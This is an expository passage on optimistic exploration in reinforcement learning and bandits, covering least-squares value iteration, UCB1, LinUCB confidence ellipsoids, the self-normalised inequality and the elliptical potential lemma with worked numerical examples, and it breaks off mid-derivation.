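# Optimistic confidence sets and exploration bonuses in least-squares reinforcement learning

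## Exploration, regret and least-squares value estimates

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which programs learn to act by trial and error. The program, or learner, takes actions in an environment with unknown rules and tries to maximize the total numerical reward it collects over time. It observes only the consequences of the actions it takes, so it must choose between exploiting the action that looks best on the data so far and exploring other actions to get better data.

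Optimism is one long-standing approach to exploration. The learner estimates how good each action could plausibly be, given the data so far, and takes the one with the highest estimate. This often means adding a bonus to each estimated value, with larger bonuses where data are scarcer. When the values are estimated by least-squares regression, researchers can derive how large the bonus must be and bound the reward the learner gives up while it learns. However, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) write in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that sharp and complete results exist only in relatively basic settings, and they mostly cover problems with finitely many states and actions.

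### The episodic setting

The learner plays $K$ episodes of $H$ steps each. At step $h$ it observes a state $s$ (such as a position on a board or a patient's condition), picks an action $a$, and receives a reward $r_h(s,a)$ between 0 and 1. The environment then draws the next state at random from a distribution $P_h(\cdot \mid s,a)$. Because this distribution depends only on the current step, state and action, the process is a Markov decision process. A policy $\pi$ assigns an action to every state at every step.

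For a policy $\pi$, $V_h^\pi(s)$ is the expected total reward from step $h$ to the end of the episode when the learner starts in state $s$ and follows $\pi$. $Q_h^\pi(s,a)$ is the same quantity when the learner first takes action $a$ and then follows $\pi$. $V_h^\star$ and $Q_h^\star$ are the best achievable values.

The Bellman backup ties one step to the next. For any function $V$ of the next state, it is the immediate reward plus the expected value of $V$ there:

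$$(\mathcal{B}_h V)(s,a) = r_h(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P_h(\cdot \mid s,a)}\, V(s').$$

The optimal values satisfy $Q_h^\star = \mathcal{B}_h V_{h+1}^\star$ and $V_h^\star(s) = \max_a Q_h^\star(s,a)$, with $V_{H+1}^\star = 0$ because nothing follows the last step. The learner doesn't know the rewards or the transition probabilities. If it did, it could compute the optimal values backwards from the last step and then act greedily, taking the action with the highest value.

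Regret measures what this ignorance costs. If the learner uses policy $\pi_k$ in episode $k$, which starts in state $s_1^k$, its regret is

$$\mathrm{Regret}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left( V_1^\star(s_1^k) - V_1^{\pi_k}(s_1^k) \right).$$

The average loss per episode tends to zero when regret grows like $\sqrt{K}$, but stays constant when regret grows in proportion to $K$.

With one step and one state, the problem reduces to a bandit, in which the learner repeatedly chooses an action and observes a noisy reward. The optimal value $Q_1^\star(s,a)$ is then the mean reward of action $a$, written $f^\star(a)$ below.

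Papers define the symbols differently, and a bound copied without its conventions can be wrong by powers of $H$. Here $T = KH$ is the number of steps, which in a bandit is the number of rounds. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses the same $K$, $H$ and $T$. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) uses $T$ for the number of episodes and scales rewards so that the total per episode is at most 1. A regret of $c\sqrt{T}$ in that notation and scaling is therefore $cH\sqrt{K}$, or $c\sqrt{HT}$, in those used here. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) keeps $H$ and $K$ but numbers the steps from 0.

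### Least-squares value iteration

Least-squares value iteration imitates the backward computation with data in place of the unknown probabilities. Suppose that $k-1$ episodes are over. The learner sets $\hat Q_{H+1} = 0$ and starts at step $H$. At each step $h$ it forms one target for every past episode $i$, the reward it received plus the estimated value of the state it reached:

$$y_h^i = r_h^i + \max_{a'} \hat Q_{h+1}(s_{h+1}^i, a').$$

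It then searches a function class $\mathcal{F}$, its set of candidate value functions, for the best fit to those targets:

$$\hat Q_h = \arg\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \sum_{i=1}^{k-1} \left( f(s_h^i, a_h^i) - y_h^i \right)^2 .$$

The algorithm then moves back to step $h-1$. Once all $H$ regressions are done, it plays the next episode greedily with respect to $\hat Q$, adds the new data, and begins again.

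Squared error is a natural choice because the targets are noisy. Each target depends on a randomly drawn next state $s_{h+1}^i$, and its average over such draws is the Bellman backup of the estimated next-step value. The mean of a random quantity minimises the expected squared distance to it, so with enough data the fit approaches the backup, provided that $\mathcal{F}$ contains it. The assumption that $\mathcal{F}$ contains the backup of every value function the algorithm may use is called completeness.

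If $\mathcal{F}$ allows a separate value for every state and action, the regression returns the average of the targets for each state-action pair. Jin and colleagues instead use linear functions $w^\top \phi(s,a)$ of known features and add a penalty $\lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$ to the squared error, which gives the regression a unique solution even before the first episode. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) treats the method as a foundation for the field and describes most popular value-learning algorithms as variations on it that save computation or tolerate a badly chosen function class.

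Least squares is a case of empirical risk minimisation, which picks the function with the smallest average loss on the data. For ordinary prediction from $n$ independent draws, with bounded outcomes and a finite class $\mathcal{F}$ that contains the true function, Foster and Rakhlin prove an expected squared error of order $\log|\mathcal{F}|/n$ on fresh draws from the same source. A learner that chooses its own actions has no such fixed source, because its estimates determine which data it sees next.

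### How a greedy learner gets stuck

Consider an example with $H = 2$. Every episode starts in the same state, where the learner goes left or right and receives no reward for either move. The left state has one action, which always gives a reward of 0.5. The right state has two actions. Action A gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, and action B always gives 0.25. The best policy goes right and takes A, for an expected reward of 0.75.

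Suppose the learner spends its first three episodes trying each route once. With probability 1/4, its one trial of A gives a reward of 0. The regression at step 2 then returns 0.5 for the left-hand action, 0 for A and 0.25 for B. The regression at step 1 returns $0 + 0.5 = 0.5$ for going left and $0 + \max(0,\, 0.25) = 0.25$ for going right. So the greedy learner goes left and receives exactly 0.5, which matches its estimate and gives no information about A. Every later fit is therefore identical. The first three episodes have regrets of 0.25, 0 and 0.5, and each later one has a regret of 0.25, so the total after $K$ episodes is exactly $K/4$, or 250 after 1,000 episodes.

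The learner can still get trapped after a lucky first draw, because the estimate for A drops below 0.5 as soon as failures outnumber successes. For a coin that succeeds with probability 3/4, this eventually happens with probability 1/3, so a greedy learner that breaks ties at random gets trapped one time in three. The example is a two-step version of a bandit that Foster and Rakhlin use for the same purpose, in which one arm always gives a reward of 1/2 and the other gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/4.

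Greedy choice fails only in some problems, and for bandits the exact conditions are known. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, define a decoy as a function in $\mathcal{F}$ that gives its own best action the correct value, although that action is in truth suboptimal. In the example, a function that gives 0.5 to the left and 0 to A is a decoy, because going left can never refute it. They prove that if a finite class contains a decoy, a greedy least-squares learner that starts with one sample of each action has a positive probability of playing the decoy's best action forever. That probability may be very small, but the expected regret still grows linearly.

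If the class contains no decoy, the greedy learner's regret grows only logarithmically. This happens, for example, when the mean rewards of two actions add up to a known number, because trying either action gives information about both. Slivkins and colleagues give these successes little weight because they show that where the greedy rule works, almost any sensible algorithm works too. They find that the greedy rule fails on almost all linear bandits, but succeeds on linear problems where the context (the state, in a one-step problem) varies enough from round to round that no deliberate exploration is needed. Their characterisation extends to episodic reinforcement learning.

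The simplest fix is to act at random occasionally. This works in a bandit with $A$ actions, but slowly. Foster and Rakhlin derive regret of order $A^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ for it, up to logarithms, compared with $\sqrt{AT}$ for an optimistic rule. In problems with many steps, it can be impractically slow. *Generalization and Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and Wen, 2014) describes a chain of $N$ states with a reward only at the far end. Until the learner first reaches that end, every reward in its data is 0, so every regression returns 0 and the learner moves at random. The expected number of episodes before it gets there is at least $2^{N-1} - 1$.

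The 2017 paper by Osband and colleagues describes a similar problem. A chest lies $N$ correct moves away and holds treasure or a bomb with equal probability, and each move toward it carries a small penalty. A greedy learner avoids the penalty and never finds out what the chest holds. Random perturbation needs on the order of $2^N$ episodes, which is about $10^{15}$ for $N = 50$. An optimistic learner assumes the chest holds treasure until it sees otherwise, heads for it whenever it knows the way, and learns the best policy within $N$ episodes.

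### From noise to a bonus

To be optimistic by the right amount, the learner needs to know how wrong its estimate could be. The starting point is an assumption about noise. A random variable $Z$ is sub-Gaussian with variance proxy $\sigma^2$ if

$$\mathbb{E}\, e^{\eta (Z - \mathbb{E}Z)} \le e^{\sigma^2 \eta^2 / 2} \quad \text{for every real } \eta,$$

which says roughly that large deviations are no likelier than for a normal variable of variance $\sigma^2$. Any reward between 0 and 1 qualifies with $\sigma^2 = 1/4$, a fact known as Hoeffding's inequality. The average of $n$ independent draws then lies within $\sqrt{2\sigma^2 \log(2/\delta)/n}$ of the true mean with probability at least $1-\delta$. For 100 draws and $\delta = 0.05$ the margin is 0.136.

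One such statement is rarely enough, because the learner compares many actions. The union bound says that the probability that any of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. So 1,000 margins all hold with probability at least 95% if each fails with probability at most 0.05/1,000. The margin depends on the number of statements only through its logarithm, so it grows from 0.136 to 0.230.

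Most useful function classes are infinite, so a plain union bound over their members gives no useful guarantee. A covering net is a finite set of functions such that every member of the class lies within a chosen distance $\varepsilon$ of one of them, and the covering number is the size of the smallest such set. For a single unknown number between 0 and 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the five values 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 form a net, and four values are not enough. Ten unknown numbers need $5^{10}$ combinations, nearly ten million, but the natural logarithm of that is only about 16. Slivkins and colleagues suggest making an infinite class finite by rounding every function value to a multiple of some small number, which is a crude way to build a net.

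A confidence set gathers the functions that the data have not ruled out. Write $x_i$ for the $i$-th past pair of state and action, and $\hat f$ for the least-squares estimate. The set is

$$\mathcal{C} = \Big\{ f \in \mathcal{F} : \sum_{i} \left( f(x_i) - \hat f(x_i) \right)^2 \le \beta \Big\},$$

and $\beta$ is its squared radius. This is the other symbol that needs care. For Jin and colleagues $\beta$ is the number that multiplies the bonus, and for Foster and Rakhlin the squared radius is $\beta^2$. Both of their $\beta$'s are $\sqrt{\beta}$ here.

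Suppose a bandit learner has tried action $a$ 100 times and action $b$ 4 times, that both estimates are 0.5, and that $\beta = 1$. The set then contains the functions with

$$100\,(f(a) - 0.5)^2 + 4\,(f(b) - 0.5)^2 \le 1,$$

so $f(a)$ can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6 and $f(b)$ anything from 0 to 1. The width at a point is the largest difference between the predictions of two functions in the set, here 0.2 at $a$ and 1 at $b$.

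A bonus is added to an estimate and is meant to be at least as large as the estimate's likely error. In this example, half the width is enough, 0.1 for $a$ and 0.5 for $b$, because the set is symmetric about the estimate. In general, an action whose value is estimated separately from $n$ trials gets a bonus of $\sqrt{\beta/n}$. The full width is always large enough if the true function is in the set, because $\hat f$ is also in the set.

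### The one-step optimism inequality

Let $U(a)$ be an upper bound on the true mean reward $f^\star(a)$ for every action $a$, and let the learner take the action $a_t$ that maximises $U$. Write $a^\star$ for the best action. Then

$$f^\star(a^\star) \;\le\; U(a^\star) \;\le\; U(a_t).$$

The first inequality holds because $U$ is an upper bound, the second because $a_t$ maximises it. Subtracting $f^\star(a_t)$ from both ends gives

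$$f^\star(a^\star) - f^\star(a_t) \;\le\; U(a_t) - f^\star(a_t).$$

The left side is the regret of the round, which depends on the best action, and the learner may never have tried that action. The right side depends only on the action the learner took, for which it receives new data. If $U = \hat f + b$ and the bonus $b$ is at least as large as the error of $\hat f$, the right side is at most $2b(a_t)$. If $U$ is the highest prediction in a confidence set that contains $f^\star$, the right side is at most the width of the set at $a_t$. The argument requires no assumption about the shape of $\mathcal{F}$.

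In the example with 100 and 4 trials, $U(a) = 0.6$ and $U(b) = 1$, so the learner takes $b$. If the true means are 0.55 and 0.4, it loses 0.15 in that round, while the inequality allows a loss of up to 0.6. As the learner repeats $b$, its estimate for $b$ moves towards 0.4 and the bonus falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$. With the estimate at 0.4, the upper bound drops below 0.6 once $b$ has more than 25 trials, and the learner goes back to $a$.

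The analysis of any algorithm of this kind must still show two things. First, the bound holds with high probability for all rounds and actions at once, even though the learner picked its own data. Second, the excess $U(a_t) - f^\star(a_t)$ shrinks fast enough for its sum over the rounds to stay small. Either is easy to achieve alone. Setting $U = 1$ everywhere gives a valid bound on rewards between 0 and 1, but the excess never shrinks, and the analysis guarantees only that regret is at most $T$. Setting $\beta = 0$ removes the bonus and brings back the greedy learner, whose upper bound for action A in the two-step example was 0 when the true value was 0.75.

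For separate actions, each trial of an action narrows the confidence set at that action. In a richer function class, how quickly the set narrows depends on how far agreement on past points forces agreement on new ones, which the eluder dimension measures. Over several steps, the error in the Bellman backup replaces the error in the reward, and regret is at most the sum of the bonuses along the path, up to a constant factor and random fluctuation. Recent proofs still handle the regression error and the sum of the bonuses separately. In *Provably Efficient Offline-to-Online Value Adaptation with General Function Approximation* (2026), one lemma shows that the bonus covers the regression error at every step, state and action, others deduce that the estimated values are never below the optimal ones, and a further lemma bounds the sum of the bonuses at the states and actions the learner visits.

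## Confidence bounds for separate actions and for linear models, 2002 to 2011

When a bandit has only a few actions and the learner estimates each one separately, both parts of the analysis take a few lines. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, gave what became the standard algorithm, UCB1 (for "upper confidence bound"), by adapting a rule that Rajeev Agrawal had published in 1995. The learner tries every action once. In each later round $t$ it takes the action with the highest value of

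$$\hat f(a) + \sqrt{\frac{2 \log t}{N(a)}},$$

where $\hat f(a)$ is the average reward of action $a$ so far and $N(a)$ is the number of past trials. The bonus shrinks each time the learner tries the action and grows slowly while the learner neglects it, so the learner never abandons an action for good.

By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of $N$ draws misses the mean by more than this bonus in a given direction with probability at most $t^{-4}$. The count $N$ depends on earlier rewards, so Auer and colleagues take a union bound over every pair of counts that the best action and a rival could have by round $t$. There are at most $t^2$ pairs, and for each pair the probability that either average misses in its given direction is at most $2t^{-4}$. The probability of a miss in round $t$ is therefore at most $2t^{-2}$, which has a finite sum over all rounds.

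Let $\Delta_a$ be the gap between the mean of the best action and that of $a$. If no bound fails, the learner takes $a$ only while twice its bonus is at least $\Delta_a$, which means at most about $8 \log T / \Delta_a^2$ times. Each trial costs $\Delta_a$, so the expected regret is at most

$$\sum_{a:\,\Delta_a > 0} \frac{8 \log T}{\Delta_a} + \Big(1 + \frac{\pi^2}{3}\Big) \sum_a \Delta_a .$$

For two actions with means 0.9 and 0.8 and 100,000 rounds, the regret bound is about 921, while always taking the worse action would give a regret of 10,000. Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that logarithmic growth is the best any algorithm can achieve here.

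The formula is useless when the gap is tiny. With means of 0.9 and 0.89 it gives about 9,210, but always taking the worse action costs only 1,000. Summing the bonuses gives a bound that doesn't depend on the gaps. Foster and Rakhlin use a bonus of $\sqrt{\beta/N}$ with $\beta = 2\log(2AT^2/\delta)$, which is large enough for all $A$ actions and all $T$ rounds at once with probability at least $1-\delta$. By the one-step optimism inequality, each round costs at most twice the bonus of the action taken. If the learner takes action $a$ a total of $N_a$ times, then

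$$\mathrm{Regret} \;\le\; A + 2\sqrt{\beta} \sum_a \sum_{n=1}^{N_a - 1} \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} \;\le\; A + 4\sqrt{\beta} \sum_a \sqrt{N_a} \;\le\; A + 4\sqrt{\beta A T}.$$

The leading $A$ accounts for the first trial of each action. The last step holds because the counts add up to $T$, and the sum of their square roots is largest when they are all equal. The bound is of order $\sqrt{AT \log T}$ for fixed $\delta$ and $A \le T$. With 10 actions and $\delta = 0.05$, it guarantees an average regret per round of at most 0.30 over 100,000 rounds and 0.035 over 10 million. Every algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt{AT}$ on some problem, so only the logarithmic factor in this rate can be removed. Foster and Rakhlin note that a more careful confidence interval removes it.

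### Linear rewards and the elliptical bonus

A website that chooses among a million advertisements can't try each one many times. It can describe each advertisement and page by a vector of $d$ features, $\phi$, and assume that the mean reward is linear in them. The reward in round $t$ is then

$$y_t = \phi_t^\top w^\star + \eta_t,$$

where $\phi_t$ is the feature vector of the chosen action, $w^\star$ is an unknown vector and $\eta_t$ is noise with mean zero. Auer (2002), in *Using Confidence Bounds for Exploitation-Exploration Trade-Offs*, applied confidence bounds to this model and improved the regret from order $T^{3/4}$ to order $T^{1/2}$. The version in common use, LinUCB, needs only ridge regression, the usual name for least squares with the penalty $\lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$. Its estimate is

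$$\hat w_t = \Lambda_t^{-1} \sum_{i<t} \phi_i y_i, \qquad \Lambda_t = \lambda I + \sum_{i<t} \phi_i \phi_i^\top .$$

The matrix $\Lambda_t$ is the regularised Gram matrix. It records how much data the learner has in each direction of feature space.

For linear functions, the summed squared difference from the least-squares estimate on past data is a quadratic form in $w - \hat w$. With the penalty included, the confidence set becomes an ellipsoid around the estimate (dropping the subscript $t$):

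$$\mathcal{C} = \left\{ w : (w - \hat w)^\top \Lambda\, (w - \hat w) \le \beta \right\}.$$

It is narrow in directions with plenty of data and wide in the others. If $w^\star$ lies inside it, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality bounds the error of the prediction at any $\phi$:

$$\left| \phi^\top (\hat w - w^\star) \right| = \left| (\Lambda^{-1/2}\phi)^\top \Lambda^{1/2}(\hat w - w^\star) \right| \le \sqrt{\phi^\top \Lambda^{-1} \phi}\; \sqrt{\beta}.$$

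The right-hand side is the elliptical bonus. It equals half the width of the ellipsoid at $\phi$, so adding it to the estimate gives the highest prediction of any $w$ in the set.

Suppose there are two features, $\lambda = 1$, and the learner has tried the unit vector along the first axis 100 times and the one along the second axis 4 times. Then $\Lambda$ is diagonal with entries 101 and 5. The factor $\sqrt{\phi^\top \Lambda^{-1}\phi}$ is $1/\sqrt{101} \approx 0.10$ along the first axis and $1/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.45$ along the second. For the unit vector halfway between the axes, it is $\sqrt{(1/101 + 1/5)/2} \approx 0.32$, even though the learner has never tried that action. If every action has its own axis, the factor for an action tried $N$ times is $1/\sqrt{N+1}$, which is the count-based bonus except for the 1 added by the penalty.

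### When the learner picks its own data

The remaining task is to find a $\beta$ for which the ellipsoid contains $w^\star$. Write $S_t = \sum_{i<t} \eta_i \phi_i$ for the accumulated noise. Substituting the model into the ridge estimate gives

$$\phi^\top(\hat w_t - w^\star) = \phi^\top \Lambda_t^{-1} S_t - \lambda\, \phi^\top \Lambda_t^{-1} w^\star .$$

The first term is a weighted sum of the noise, in which $\eta_i$ has weight $c_i = \phi^\top \Lambda_t^{-1} \phi_i$. The second term comes from the penalty, and its size is at most $\sqrt{\lambda}\,\lVert w^\star \rVert \sqrt{\phi^\top \Lambda_t^{-1}\phi}$.

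In an ordinary regression, the experimenter chooses all the $\phi_i$ before seeing any outcome, so the weights are constants. Their squares add up to at most $\phi^\top \Lambda_t^{-1}\phi$. For independent sub-Gaussian noise with variance proxy $\sigma^2$, the first term is therefore at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(2/\delta)}\,\sqrt{\phi^\top \Lambda_t^{-1}\phi}$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, and the multiplier $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(2/\delta)}$ does not depend on the dimension $d$.

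This argument fails for a bandit learner because $\Lambda_t$ contains actions that the learner chose after seeing earlier rewards, so the weight on $\eta_i$ depends on $\eta_i$ itself. For example, suppose an action gives a reward of $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the learner stops choosing it after a first loss but tries it once more after a first win. The average reward is then $-1$ with probability 1/2, and 0 or 1 with probability 1/4 each. Its expected value is $-1/4$, although every draw has mean zero, because the first reward gets a weight of 1 if it is a loss and only 1/2 if it is a win.

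The problem is mild with separate actions. We can treat each action's rewards as a list fixed in advance, with the learner deciding only how far down to read. There are at most $T$ stopping points, so a union bound covers them. In the linear model, however, the weights depend on the whole sequence of actions, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with $T$. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011) write in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits* that several authors missed this difficulty, including Li and colleagues, whose 2010 paper introduced LinUCB for recommending news articles.

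Chu, Li and colleagues (2011), in *Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoff Functions*, restore independence by sorting the rounds into about $\log T$ levels, following a device of Auer's, and fitting a separate regression at each level. If every remaining action has a bonus of at most $2^{-s}$ at level $s$, the algorithm discards the actions that look clearly worse and moves to the next level. Otherwise, it plays an action with a larger bonus and assigns the round to level $s$. Once all bonuses are below $1/\sqrt{T}$, it instead plays the action with the highest upper bound and does not assign the round to any level. Whether a round joins a level depends on the features at that level and on rewards from earlier levels, but never on rewards at the level itself, so the ordinary bound applies to each regression.

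For $A$ actions per round, this gives regret of order $\sqrt{dT}$ up to logarithms of $A$ and $T$, and Chu and colleagues prove a lower bound of order $\sqrt{dT}$. However, each regression ignores the data at all the other levels. They write that plain LinUCB is probably sufficient in practice, and they modify it only because they can't analyse it directly.

### The self-normalised inequality

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues analyse the plain algorithm. They assume that, given everything up to and including the choice of $\phi_i$, the noise $\eta_i$ is sub-Gaussian with mean zero and variance proxy $\sigma^2$. They place no restriction on how the learner chooses. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, for all $t$ at once,

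$$S_t^\top \Lambda_t^{-1} S_t \;\le\; \sigma^2 \left( \log\frac{\det \Lambda_t}{\lambda^d} + 2 \log\frac{1}{\delta} \right).$$

The name "self-normalised" refers to the left-hand side, which measures the accumulated noise on a scale set by the same feature vectors that weight it. *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes* (2011) traces the study of such quantities back to Student, whose t-statistic divides an average by an estimate of its own spread.

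For the proof, set $\sigma = 1$ and fix any vector $x$. Define

$$M_t(x) = \exp\Big( x^\top S_t - \tfrac12 \sum_{i<t} (x^\top \phi_i)^2 \Big).$$

Each new round multiplies $M_t(x)$ by $\exp(\eta_t\, x^\top\phi_t - \frac12 (x^\top \phi_t)^2)$. The learner has already chosen $\phi_t$ when the noise arrives, so the sub-Gaussian condition makes the expected value of this factor at most 1. Therefore $\mathbb{E}\,M_t(x) \le 1$ for all $t$, however the learner picks its actions.

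The most informative $x$ would be the one that maximises $M_t(x)$, but it depends on the data, and the inequality holds only for an $x$ chosen in advance. The solution is to average over all $x$, drawn from a Gaussian with mean zero and covariance $\lambda^{-1}I$ that has nothing to do with the data. The average $\bar M_t$ still has expectation at most 1, and the integral has a closed form:

$$\bar M_t = \left( \frac{\lambda^d}{\det \Lambda_t} \right)^{1/2} \exp\Big( \tfrac12\, S_t^\top \Lambda_t^{-1} S_t \Big).$$

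By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative random variable with expectation at most 1 exceeds $1/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$. Taking logarithms of $\bar M_t \le 1/\delta$ gives the bound for a fixed round $t$. To make the bound hold for all rounds at once, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues apply the same argument at the random time when the bound first fails, an idea they trace to David Freedman's 1975 work. Avoiding a union bound over rounds by itself removes a factor of $\log T$ from the confidence set.

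If $\lVert w^\star \rVert \le B$, adding the penalty term gives the radius

$$\sqrt{\beta} = \sigma \sqrt{\log\frac{\det \Lambda_t}{\lambda^d} + 2\log\frac1\delta} + \sqrt{\lambda}\,B .$$

For feature vectors of length at most 1, the logarithm of the determinant ratio is at most $d\log(1 + T/(\lambda d))$, so $\beta$ is of order $d \log T$. In the example with entries 101 and 5, the determinant is 505. With $\sigma = 1/2$, $B = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the radius is 2.75, and the bonuses are 0.27 along the first axis, 1.23 along the second and 0.89 along the diagonal. The bonus of 1.23 is larger than the whole range of rewards between 0 and 1, so the bound is uninformative after only four trials along the second axis. The earlier formula of Dani, Hayes and Kakade (2008) would give a radius of about 60.

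The proof needs no covering net, because the Gaussian average handles all directions together. Foster and Rakhlin instead cover the set of possible $w$ with a finite net and apply a union bound, a method that extends to nonlinear classes, which have no Gram matrix. Their squared radius is also of order $d\log T$, but with much larger constants. For rewards between $-1$ and 1, ten features, 10,000 rounds and $\delta = 0.05$, their multiplier is about 229, and the self-normalised one is about 9.7. Much of that difference comes from constants that Foster and Rakhlin did not try to tune.

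Recent lower bounds suggest that a better proof could not remove the factor of $\sqrt{d}$ here, although the ordinary regression bound has no such factor. Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression*, study kernel regression, a version of the same method with infinitely many features, in which the logarithm of the determinant can grow like a power of $T$. They construct a kernel and a rule for picking points adaptively such that the error at a point fixed in advance reaches the order of the self-normalised bound with probability at least 6/11. A radius that holds for every kernel and every way of choosing actions can therefore improve on that bound by at most a constant factor. The question is still open for the Matérn and squared exponential kernels, which are the most widely used.

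### The elliptical potential lemma

The bonuses must also have a small sum. Write $u_t = \phi_t^\top \Lambda_t^{-1}\phi_t$ for the squared factor at the action taken. The elliptical potential lemma states that if every $\phi_t$ has length at most 1 and $\lambda \ge 1$, then

$$\sum_{t=1}^T u_t \;\le\; 2\log\frac{\det\Lambda_{T+1}}{\lambda^d} \;\le\; 2d \log\Big(1 + \frac{T}{\lambda d}\Big).$$

The proof follows the determinant. Adding $\phi_t\phi_t^\top$ to the Gram matrix multiplies its determinant by exactly $1 + u_t$, so

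$$\det \Lambda_{T+1} = \lambda^d \prod_{t=1}^T (1 + u_t).$$

Under the assumptions, $u_t$ lies between 0 and 1, so $u_t \le 2\log(1+u_t)$. Summing over the rounds gives the first inequality. The second inequality follows from bounding the determinant, which is the product of the $d$ eigenvalues. Their sum is the trace, which is at most $\lambda d + T$. A product of positive numbers with a given sum is largest when they are equal, so the determinant is at most $(\lambda + T/d)^d$.

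For a fixed $\beta$, the volume of the ellipsoid is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\det\Lambda}$. Trying an action with a large bonus reduces the volume sharply, and the bound on the trace limits how often that can happen. In the running example, one trial of the diagonal raises the determinant from 505 to 558. This multiplies it by $1 + 0.105$, where 0.105 is the square of the diagonal's factor, 0.32. The same trial lowers the factor along the second axis from 0.447 to 0.427, because the diagonal has a component along that axis. The squared factors of the 104 trials that produced the original matrix sum to 7.3, which is below the lemma's bound of $2\log 505 \approx 12.4$. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues credit most of the argument to Dani, Hayes and Kakade, and trace the idea to work by Lai, Robbins and Wei in 1979.

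### Regret of order d√T

Each round costs at most $2\sqrt{\beta u_t}$ by the optimism inequality. With $\beta$ at its final, largest value, a second use of Cauchy-Schwarz and then the lemma give

$$\mathrm{Regret} \;\le\; 2\sqrt{\beta}\sum_{t=1}^T \sqrt{u_t} \;\le\; 2\sqrt{\beta\, T \sum_{t=1}^T u_t} \;\le\; 2\sqrt{2 \beta\, d\, T \log\Big(1 + \frac{T}{\lambda d}\Big)} .$$

Since $\beta$ is of order $d\log T$, the regret bound is of order $d\sqrt{T}\log T$. The bound doesn't depend on the number of actions, so the set of actions may be infinite and may change from round to round. For ten features, a million rounds and the same $\sigma$, $B$, $\lambda$ and $\delta$ as in the running example, the bound is about 0.20 per round.

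Treating $A$ separate actions as a linear problem with $d = A$ gives a bound of $A\sqrt{T}$ up to logarithms. This is worse than the count-based bound by a factor of $\sqrt{A}$, because the ellipsoid bounds prediction errors in every direction of an $A$-dimensional space, while the learner uses only the $A$ axes. The approach of Chu and colleagues saves a factor of $\sqrt{d}$ for the same reason when there are few actions. With infinitely many actions, no algorithm can beat order $d\sqrt{T}$ in the worst case. The upper bound is larger by a factor of $\log T$. Ben Yahmed, Abeille and colleagues (2026), in *Does LinUCB Need Valid Confidence Sets?*, attribute one factor of $\sqrt{\log T}$ to the radius and another to the potential lemma.

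They also ask what happens if the learner replaces $\sqrt\beta$ by an arbitrary constant $\alpha > 0$, perhaps one far too small for the ellipsoid to contain $w^\star$. For a fixed set of actions shaped like a ball or an ellipsoid, they prove regret of order

$$\frac{\alpha^2 + \beta}{\alpha}\,\sqrt{dT},$$

up to factors of $\log\log T$. The bound is smallest at $\alpha = \sqrt{\beta}$, where it saves a factor of $\sqrt{\log T}$ over the classical result. A multiplier ten times smaller makes it only about five times larger. On a curved set, the best action shifts whenever the optimistic $w$ shifts, so even a small bonus tilts the choice towards neglected directions, and the learner's data grow in all of them. In their simulations on the unit ball, regret grew like $\sqrt{t}$ even when the ellipsoid missed the true parameter in most rounds.

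This effect disappears when the action set has corners. On a polygon, a small bonus can lead the learner to choose the same corner round after round, so it gets no data that would change its choice. Ben Yahmed and colleagues construct a polygon on which every sufficiently small $\alpha$ leads to linear regret with constant probability. A guarantee for arbitrary action sets therefore can't hold for arbitrarily small $\alpha$.

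## Confidence sets for any function class: covering nets and union bounds, from 2013

The self-normalised inequality relies on the Gram matrix, so it covers only rewards that are linear in known features. In *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling*, Russo and Van Roy (2013) construct a confidence set for any class of bounded functions. They remark that the construction is surprisingly simple, given how much work the linear case had needed. Their main subject is posterior sampling, which picks each action with its posterior probability of being the best, and they use the confidence sets only to bound the algorithm's regret. An optimistic learner can also use the sets to choose its actions, and Russo and Van Roy analyse that algorithm in *Eluder Dimension and the Sample Complexity of Optimistic Exploration*.

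In round $i$ the learner picks a point $x_i$, which is an action or a state together with an action, and observes

$$y_i = f^\star(x_i) + \eta_i .$$

The true function $f^\star$ belongs to the class $\mathcal{F}$, and every function in $\mathcal{F}$ takes values between 0 and $C$. As in the linear model, the noise $\eta_i$ has mean zero and is sub-Gaussian given the past, with variance proxy $\sigma^2$, and the learner may choose its points by any rule. Bandit rewards satisfy this noise condition, but the targets in value iteration may not, because they contain a value estimate that the learner fitted to the same data. In that case, the union bound must also cover the possible value functions.

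### One wrong function against the true one

Fix a function $f$ before any data arrive. Let $L_t(f) = \sum_{i<t} (f(x_i) - y_i)^2$ be its squared error on the data available in round $t$, and let $D_i = f(x_i) - f^\star(x_i)$. Because $f(x_i) - y_i = D_i - \eta_i$, the squared noise cancels when we subtract the error of the true function:

$$L_t(f) - L_t(f^\star) = \sum_{i<t} D_i^2 - 2\sum_{i<t} D_i \eta_i .$$

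The first sum grows whenever the learner tries a point where $f$ is wrong. The second sum has mean zero, and its magnitude is typically at most about $2\sigma\sqrt{\sum D_i^2}$. Noise can therefore make a wrong function look better than the true one, but only while $\sum D_i^2$ is small.

To make this precise for all rounds at once, take any $\lambda > 0$ and define

$$M_t = \exp\Big( 2\lambda \sum_{i<t} D_i\eta_i - 2\lambda^2\sigma^2 \sum_{i<t} D_i^2 \Big).$$

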